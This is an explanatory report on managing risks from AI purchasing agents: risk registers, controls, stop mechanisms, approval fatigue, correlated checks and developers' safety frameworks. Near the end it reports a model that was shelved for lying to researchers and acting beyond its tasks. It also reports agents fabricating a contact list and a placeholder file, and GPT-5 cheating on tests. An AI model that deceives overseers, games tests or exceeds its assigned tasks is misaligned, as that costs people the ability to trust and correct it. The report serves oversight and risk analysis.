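The effects of changes can also multiply, as the factors did in the invoice fraud example. If a new model doubles the number of harmful orders to 20 a year and detection falls to 60%, staff miss eight orders and the loss is $400,000. Either change alone would add $100,000 to the original $100,000 loss, so adding the two increases would give a total of $300,000.

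Once the company has removed double counting and used the same assumptions throughout, it can add the average losses, even for risks that tend to occur together. It can't add the ranges the same way. The upper ends add up to $530,000, which is too pessimistic if the three risks are unrelated, because they are unlikely to all cause such high losses. But all three controls depend on the same staff, and if those staff have lost their skills, high losses from all three risks become more likely to occur together.

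Some combinations of risks deserve their own entry. NIST gives the example of a website and a telephone help desk that both fail, which may call for a third entry because customers then have no way to get help. The manufacturer's equivalent is a shared fault that occurs after staff have lost practice. They would have to place urgent orders by hand, with less time to check each one, while their suppliers were dealing with the same fault. The $2 million estimate assumes that ordering by hand works, so the combined loss could be much higher.

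### Risks that one company can't see alone

Combining departments' registers can reveal problems that no single department would notice. In the method NIST describes for large organisations, each risk keeps an identifier that leads back to its original entry, and managers convert the ratings to a common scale and merge duplicates. For example, three departments may each have recorded a different theft of confidential documents, and the combined entry shows that they need a shared defence.

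NIST's procedure ends at the top of one organisation. Three kinds of risk from purchasing agents extend further:

- **Failures at the same time.** As in the example of 200 firms, each company's record looks the same whether its agent fails independently or along with everyone else's.
- **Harm to outsiders.** If 30 customers each move orders worth 1% of a small supplier's sales to a larger rival, the supplier loses 30% of its sales. Each customer sees only a minor change in its own purchasing.
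- **Weak signals.** One strange instruction on a web page looks like a curiosity. The same instruction in the logs of 50 companies looks like a campaign.

Several organisations could keep a shared register, and each has a different weakness. A model provider can quickly see activity across its own customers but not its rivals', and it has a commercial reason to play down faults in its own model. An insurer gets good information about losses, but late and only from clients who claim. A regulator can require companies to report, but its powers usually stop at the border.

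Industry bodies are another option. NIST's list of sources of threat information includes Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. These centers would suit hidden instructions and shared faults fairly well. Gradual risks would be harder to record, because members would have to send in measurements every quarter even when nothing had happened. The most workable arrangement seems to be an industry body that collects the data and a regulator that can demand it from companies that refuse, though this would still miss harm that crosses industries.

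Companies would be reluctant to share full entries, since a list of weak controls would help attackers. A shared register could work with only the date of each failure, the model and version, the number of tasks, and the latest level of each tracked quantity. The keeper would need to know which company sent each report in order to spot duplicates, but wouldn't have to publish the company's name.

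The measurements would also need a common test. A company whose tester plants obvious errors might report 95% detection, while a company with a more careful tester reports 70%. Comparing the two figures would favor the company with the easier test.

Merging registers can erase the information that makes a shared register useful. NIST allows managers to leave out risks that are too rare or too small to matter at the next level up. Because small losses can be large in total, the keeper should add them up across companies before deciding which risks to drop. NIST also suggests filling missing columns with a default value such as "N/A" or 0. In the column for rate of change, 0 would mark a risk as stable when nobody has measured whether it is changing.

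### How a register becomes useless

A register can look exact when the evidence behind it is weak. Quinn and colleagues warn that risk analysis without supporting data can amount to "little more than a guess", but one of their own examples shows how a guess can produce a precise figure. They assume a 70% chance that hackers target a health database, a 30% chance that the attack works, and a cost of $1.3–2.5 million. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of $273,000 to $525,000. That range reflects uncertainty about the cost but not about the two probabilities. If the probabilities could be anywhere from 50% to 90% and from 15% to 45%, the range would run from about $100,000 to $1 million.

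The manufacturer's 10-month estimate has the same weakness. It comes from two tests, in which staff caught 86 and then 80 of 100 planted errors. With samples this small, the results are compatible with anything from a drop of 16 points in a quarter to a rise of 4. Staff could therefore reach the threshold in less than four months, or they may not be getting worse at all. With 1,000 planted errors in each test and the same percentages, the estimated time would narrow to between about 6 and 22 months, but the company would have to plant an error in roughly one order in 25.

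A cheaper response is to record the wide range and look for other evidence, such as how long staff spend on each order. The company should probably also start some practice sessions now, because they cost little and, if the decline is real, a few more quarters of testing could use up most of the time left.

Even a good estimate can become misleading if it isn't updated. If the manufacturer reviews its register once a year and detection keeps falling by 2 points a month, the entry for mistaken orders will still show $100,000 in month 12, when the true rate has reached $220,000. A colour-coded rating would hide the change just as much.

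NIST suggests checking periodically, such as monthly, that each risk still has the right owner. Quinn and colleagues' detail record also includes the date of the current status and a follow-up date. For agents, scheduled checks aren't enough, so a new model, tool or permission should also prompt a review of every entry that relies on old test results.

The person responsible for a number shouldn't be the only one who measures it. If the training manager's bonus depends on the detection rate, the planted errors may gradually become easier to spot. Someone else should choose them, and the company should reuse some types of error each quarter so that results remain comparable. It should also record who made each estimate. Quinn and colleagues recommend checking experts' past accuracy and giving more weight to those who have been more accurate.

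NIST advises reviewing the register every year to archive risks that no longer matter, and checking the archive for any that have returned. A gradual risk can reasonably be archived when the tracked quantity has stayed far from its threshold over several tests and the cause has gone, for instance because staff now place a share of the orders themselves. A year without losses is a poor reason to archive it. Accepted risks also need measuring because, as NIST points out, they can later grow beyond what the company meant to tolerate.

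Keeping these records takes time, so a company should track only quantities that it will measure and that could change a decision. Four entries with current figures and realistic ranges are more useful than 50 that nobody has looked at since the agent was deployed.

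## What reduces the risks, and how much is left?

Each entry in the manufacturer's register names a control, but controls act on different parts of a risk. In an invented example, the office's purchasing agent stores a wrong price 12 times a year. Each error causes €100 a day in overpayments until someone corrects it. Noticing the error takes eight days, and correcting it takes two more. The yearly loss is 12 × €100 × 10, or €12,000, and it grows by 20% a year because the buyers who maintain the price list are losing practice.

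| Illustration: what the control halves | Example | Loss this year | Loss in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No control | €12,000 | €29,900 |
| Likelihood | Take prices only from approved catalogues | €6,000 | €14,900 |
| Size of each harm | Smaller maximum order | €6,000 | €14,900 |
| Time to detect | Daily price comparison | €7,200 | €17,900 |
| Time to recover | Backup of the price list | €10,800 | €26,900 |
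| Growth of the loss | Regular practice for the buyers | €12,000 | €19,300 |

Practice saves nothing in the first year, so a company that compares controls by their immediate savings would not choose it. But after about eight years, it reduces the yearly loss more than cutting the number of errors in half does.

### Who can apply a control?

In their August 2026 framework for agents that work across organisations, Reid and colleagues sort controls into four types. Prevention controls stop a failure from happening. Recovery controls detect a failure under way and limit the damage. Assurance activities test whether the other controls work. The other three types depend on foundational controls, such as logs and agent identities.

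One of their main prevention controls is the structured handoff, in which agents pass each other forms instead of free text. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for flights to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot forwards the request as a sentence, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the fields for airport and fare class would be blank, and the booking agent would have to ask.

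Which controls are available depends on who governs the agents:

| Setting | Example for the office | New difficulty | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | A stock agent instructs the purchasing agent | Errors pass from agent to agent | The office |
| Several organisations share rules | Suppliers' agents sell in an online marketplace | Interests differ, and no firm can undo a deal alone | The office and the marketplace |
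| No common authority | The agent deals with an unknown seller's agent on the open internet | Nobody vouches for the seller | The office for its own agent; otherwise only collective action |

Reid and colleagues illustrate the shared setting with a company that lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. The company could have prevented this on its own by making the agent check again before committing. A cooling-off period would have let the company cancel the deal afterwards, but only the marketplace can provide one.

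Reid and colleagues advise treating every other agent on the open internet as untrusted. No widely trusted body yet issues identities that agents could use to verify each other, so the office's best option there is to limit the harm its own agent can do.

The framework offers a selection of controls for each organisation to choose from. It is more useful for working out who has to act than for estimating how much risk remains.

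### Ten principles

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agenda for AI safety research with over 100 contributors from 13 countries. The last column of the table relates each principle to the parts of a risk described above.

| Principle | What it requires | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the permissions that the current task needs | Likelihood, size |
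| Traceable identity | A verifiable link from each agent to whoever authorised it | Detection |
| Auditability | Records from which others can reconstruct what happened | Detection, recovery |
| Validated deployment | Tests and release criteria that match the agent's autonomy | Likelihood |
| Adversarial resilience | Ability to withstand, detect and recover from attacks | Likelihood, recovery |
| Multi-agent stability | Protection against failures that arise between agents | Size |
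| Runtime assurance | Checks that a running agent still behaves as it did when approved | Detection, growth |
| Interruptibility | Ways to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent that it can't tamper with | Size, recovery |
| Legibility | Explanations of the agent's decisions that people can understand | Detection |
| Human oversight | Human decisions at defined points | Likelihood |

The most mature practices, such as least privilege, are those that developers could borrow from ordinary security engineering. Practices are least mature for multi-agent systems and the supply chain of tools that agents use. Testing and deployment also have fewer established methods than the other stages. Legibility is a common legal requirement but hard to achieve, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

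Bengio and colleagues mostly document who recommends or uses each practice. If several competing developers use a practice, it is probably feasible, but their use of it is only weak evidence that it prevents harm.

### Permissions and stop buttons

For agents, least privilege means that permissions change with the task, whereas companies usually give an employee a fixed set. The purchasing agent, for example, would have no access to the company card while it compares prices. The limits also have to cover both files and network connections. Anthropic argues that a compromised agent with access to one can use it to escape the limits on the other. OpenAI's Codex coding agents start with network access off and can edit files only in the current workspace.

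In tests of RATION, adding a list of permitted tools to other limits made attacks somewhat less successful, which is the closest thing to a measured effect. In practice, much depends on whoever installs the agent. Huawei Cloud warns that the open-source agent OpenClaw has all the user's permissions when it runs directly on a computer, so an attacker who compromises it controls the machine. Huawei Cloud also tells users not to grant permissions with a single click to save time.

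Interruptibility requires a stop mechanism outside the agent's control, which can work gradually. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework first slows the agent's tool calls, then isolates sensitive resources, and uses a permanent kill switch only in critical cases. Stopping an agent doesn't undo its earlier actions, so Google Cloud suggests grouping actions so that people can reverse them together. Reid and colleagues add that a supervising agent may have started others, which can keep running after it stops. They recommend that a shutdown signal reach all of them, and that each have a time limit in case the signal fails to reach it.

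A stop button only helps if an alert prompts someone to press it in time. If an agent performs 20 actions a minute, it will complete 600 before an alert reaches a person if the alert takes 30 minutes, and 20 if it takes one minute.

Bengio and colleagues give no figures for how much harm stop mechanisms prevent. The best related evidence is the test in which GPT-5 cheated far less often when it could flag a task for a person. That test let the agent stop itself, which takes less effort than interrupting it but doesn't help if the agent keeps going. The EU AI Act will require a way for people to interrupt high-risk systems. But Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the EU has delayed its high-risk obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, and that many agents may not count as high-risk.

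### Approval fatigue

Singapore's government framework for agents lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set. OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

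Such selection is necessary because reviewers' attention runs out, as Anthropic's test of approvals suggested. In an invented example, the office's agent proposes 200 orders a day and a colleague has time to check 40 properly. Skimming all 200 catches 30% of the harmful orders, while checking only the 40 riskiest catches 90% of the harmful ones among those 40. If the 40 include four-fifths of all harmful orders, the colleague catches 72% overall. Skimming catches more only if the 40 include less than a third of the harmful orders.

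The method for sorting orders is therefore a control that needs its own tests, such as checks on a random sample of the "low-risk" orders. Reid and colleagues also recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent and reverse its actions. Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

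Bengio and colleagues favour relaxing approvals as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible when the evidence is strong, but even a long record without mistakes doesn't rule out a worrying failure rate. Fewer approvals also give the reviewer less practice and fewer chances to discover mistakes. Autonomy should be as easy to reduce as to extend. Amazon Web Services describes systems that automatically lose some autonomy after a security event, and a change of model also seems a good reason to reduce autonomy.

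### Limits on groups of agents

Some limits on groups of agents are simple to set. If every agent can start three others, a single agent grows to a group of 364 after five rounds of delegation, while a limit of two rounds keeps the total at 13. Anthropic's service for managing agents limits both the depth of delegation and the number of agents running at once. Tencent Cloud runs each agent on its own operating system kernel, so that a crash in one doesn't affect others on the same machine.

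Agents with different owners are harder to limit. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest insurer, which then raises its price, so they all switch again. A marketplace could require a delay before each switch, or pause trading when too many agents move together, as stock exchanges do with "circuit breakers". For limits on shared resources, Reid and colleagues would keep the exact triggers secret so that agents can't exploit them. Voluntary restraint is a poor substitute, because agents that hold back lose out to those that don't. Huang and colleagues' shared-server scenario showed that instructions may not be enough either.

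These arguments are plausible, but neither Reid and colleagues nor Bengio and colleagues measure how much such limits reduce harm among language-model agents. On the open internet, no single operator could halt a spreading failure, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that tried.

### Three checks with one blind spot

How much risk remains depends heavily on whether the controls fail together. Suppose the agent reviews its own order, then a second model does, then a colleague, and each check catches 90% of the faults. If the checks are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of faults get past all three.

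Now suppose that none of them can detect 2% of faults, perhaps because all three rely on the same supplier catalogue and the error is in the catalogue. Each check still catches 90% overall, so out of every 100 faults it misses those two and eight of the other 98. The share that gets past all three is

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times \left(\frac{0.08}{0.98}\right)^3 \approx 2.05\%$$

This is about 20 times the figure for independent checks, and more checks of the same kind would hardly help:

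| Illustration: number of checks | Faults missed, independent checks | Faults missed, shared 2% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

A weaker check of a different kind would reduce the risk more. If phoning the supplier caught only half of all faults, including half of those in the blind spot, it would cut the 2.05% to about 1%.

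Testing each check separately wouldn't reveal the blind spot, since every check scores 90% with or without it. The office would have to send the same faults through all three. If it planted 100 typical faults, at least one would get past every check 87% of the time with the blind spot and 10% without it. But this works only if the planted faults are typical, and a tester who has never thought of an error in the catalogue won't plant one.

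Checks that use language models are especially likely to share blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

### What restrictions cost

Controls also make agents less useful, as the developers at IBM found. Reid and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they consulted companies. Customer-facing agents mostly have narrow jobs and strict limits. Many of the more ambitious systems never get past the experimental stage, because risk assessors won't approve an agent whose possible actions nobody can list. Limiting the agent enough to win approval also narrows what it can do.

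Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on the type of loss it prevents. Suppose the office makes staff handle every order from a new supplier. This prevents an expected loss of €5,000 a year but costs €8,000, because staff handle 400 more orders at €20 each. If the prevented losses are small and frequent, the office is better off without the rule. If the rule instead removes a 1-in-400 chance each year of losing €2 million and closing, it could well be worth the extra €3,000.

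### Controls for systemic and gradual harm

The ten principles address agents that malfunction or that people misuse or compromise. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that work as engineered but pursue misaligned goals, and harms that spread through society to people unconnected with the agent. They also don't cover how to find new risks or retire an agent safely, and they leave agents that improve themselves to future work. Reid and colleagues also exclude gradual harm to society, but they warn that people could slowly lose influence even if every handover to an agent looks reasonable and stays well controlled. Four other measures could help fill these gaps.

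**Diversity of models** makes shared failures smaller. Suppose the 200 firms in the example use four models instead of one, with 50 firms on each, and each model has a bad update on 1% of days. If the updates fail independently, some firms lose their agents on about 4% of days instead of 1%, but usually only 50 firms at a time. An average of two firms a day still lose their agents, but all 200 lose them together on only one day in 100 million.

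Model diversity is less effective against shared mistakes in judgement. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked for the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A record of who had created the file, and from what source, would probably have helped more than adding a model from another company.

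**Limits on deployment** can be temporary or permanent. A phased rollout exposes few customers to a fault that shows up quickly, but a three-month pilot would not reveal a loss of knowledge that takes 28 months to become serious. A permanent limit, such as keeping a share of orders for staff, works better against gradual harms because it preserves an alternative to the agent. But it has a running cost, and a firm that adopts one alone may lose business to rivals that don't. Limits meant to protect a whole market therefore probably need a regulator or an industry agreement.

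**Exercises that preserve skill** act directly on the growth of harm. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a proportion of decisions for people, which keeps reviewers engaged and maintains the skills they need. The earlier model of lost knowledge gives a rough idea of how many. If 5% of the damage heals each month, keeping the total below 30 points means cutting the monthly harm from 2 points to less than

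$$30 \times 0.05 = 1.5 \text{ points}$$

If the harm is proportional to the share of work the agent does, the buyers need to keep more than a quarter of the orders. But the harm to real skills may not be proportional. A buyer who reorders the same paper every week gets little practice at spotting fraud, so a smaller set of difficult orders, some with planted errors, might be more useful than a quarter of the routine ones. The office should measure whether the buyers catch more errors afterwards.

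**Fixed baselines** make slow changes visible, though they don't reduce harm by themselves. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing an agent with an internal baseline, because the environment around it keeps changing. A booking agent that passed its tests alongside a few rivals may face dozens six months later. Reid and colleagues also recommend updating the tests to match current conditions. A company needs the old tests to show whether the agent has changed, and the new ones to show whether it is still good enough. A fixed baseline also prevents the gradual increase in risk that can occur when developers look only at marginal risk.

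### Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out a procedure for deciding whether the risks of the most capable models are acceptable. The code is voluntary, and providers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each systemic risk, as the Act defines the term, the provider sets measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the one the model has reached. The provider then explains which tiers it considers acceptable and why, and adds a safety margin because tests can be wrong and safeguards can fail.

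The provider may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, both individually and together. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risks again.

The Code sets no maximum probability of harm, so two providers could both follow it and accept very different levels of risk. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that so much discretion, together with industry's role in setting standards, could weaken the constraints on agents. The Code does make providers commit to criteria that regulators can examine.

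Developers' published criteria have been vague so far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new research.

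All 12 companies scored below 25% on risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. None expressed it as a combination of severity and probability. For example, xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse but gave no probability, so it is unclear whether xAI would accept a one-in-ten chance of such an event or only one in a million. No company showed that its safeguards would keep the residual risk below its tolerance.

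The companies did even worse on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Nine scored 0%, and the other three scored at most 10%. Most policies concentrate on a few known categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An earlier OpenAI policy included a dedicated programme for identifying new categories of risk, so such a commitment is possible.

Stelling and colleagues scored published commitments, which may be stricter or laxer than what a company does in practice. The scores also depend on their judgement and on a deliberately ambitious standard. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the policy of G42, which came third. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, and its February 2026 replacement dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. The findings on risk tolerance and unknown risks are more convincing than the ranking, because nearly every company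 had the same gaps.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can judge the remaining risk to be too high even without a published numerical limit. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026 because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) gives the same reason, citing The New York Times. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help,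 so the company probably gave up a lot by cancelling it.

It is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence of how much risk OpenAI accepts in the models it does release. The policy that Stelling and colleagues reviewed defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't state what probability of such harm was acceptable. It also left the final decision to OpenAI's leadership, although the board could reverse it. Outsiders therefore couldn't have worked out from the policy how much risk OpenAI would accept.

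The reported problems were also ones that testers can observe within a single task, unlike a gradual loss of skill among the model's users.
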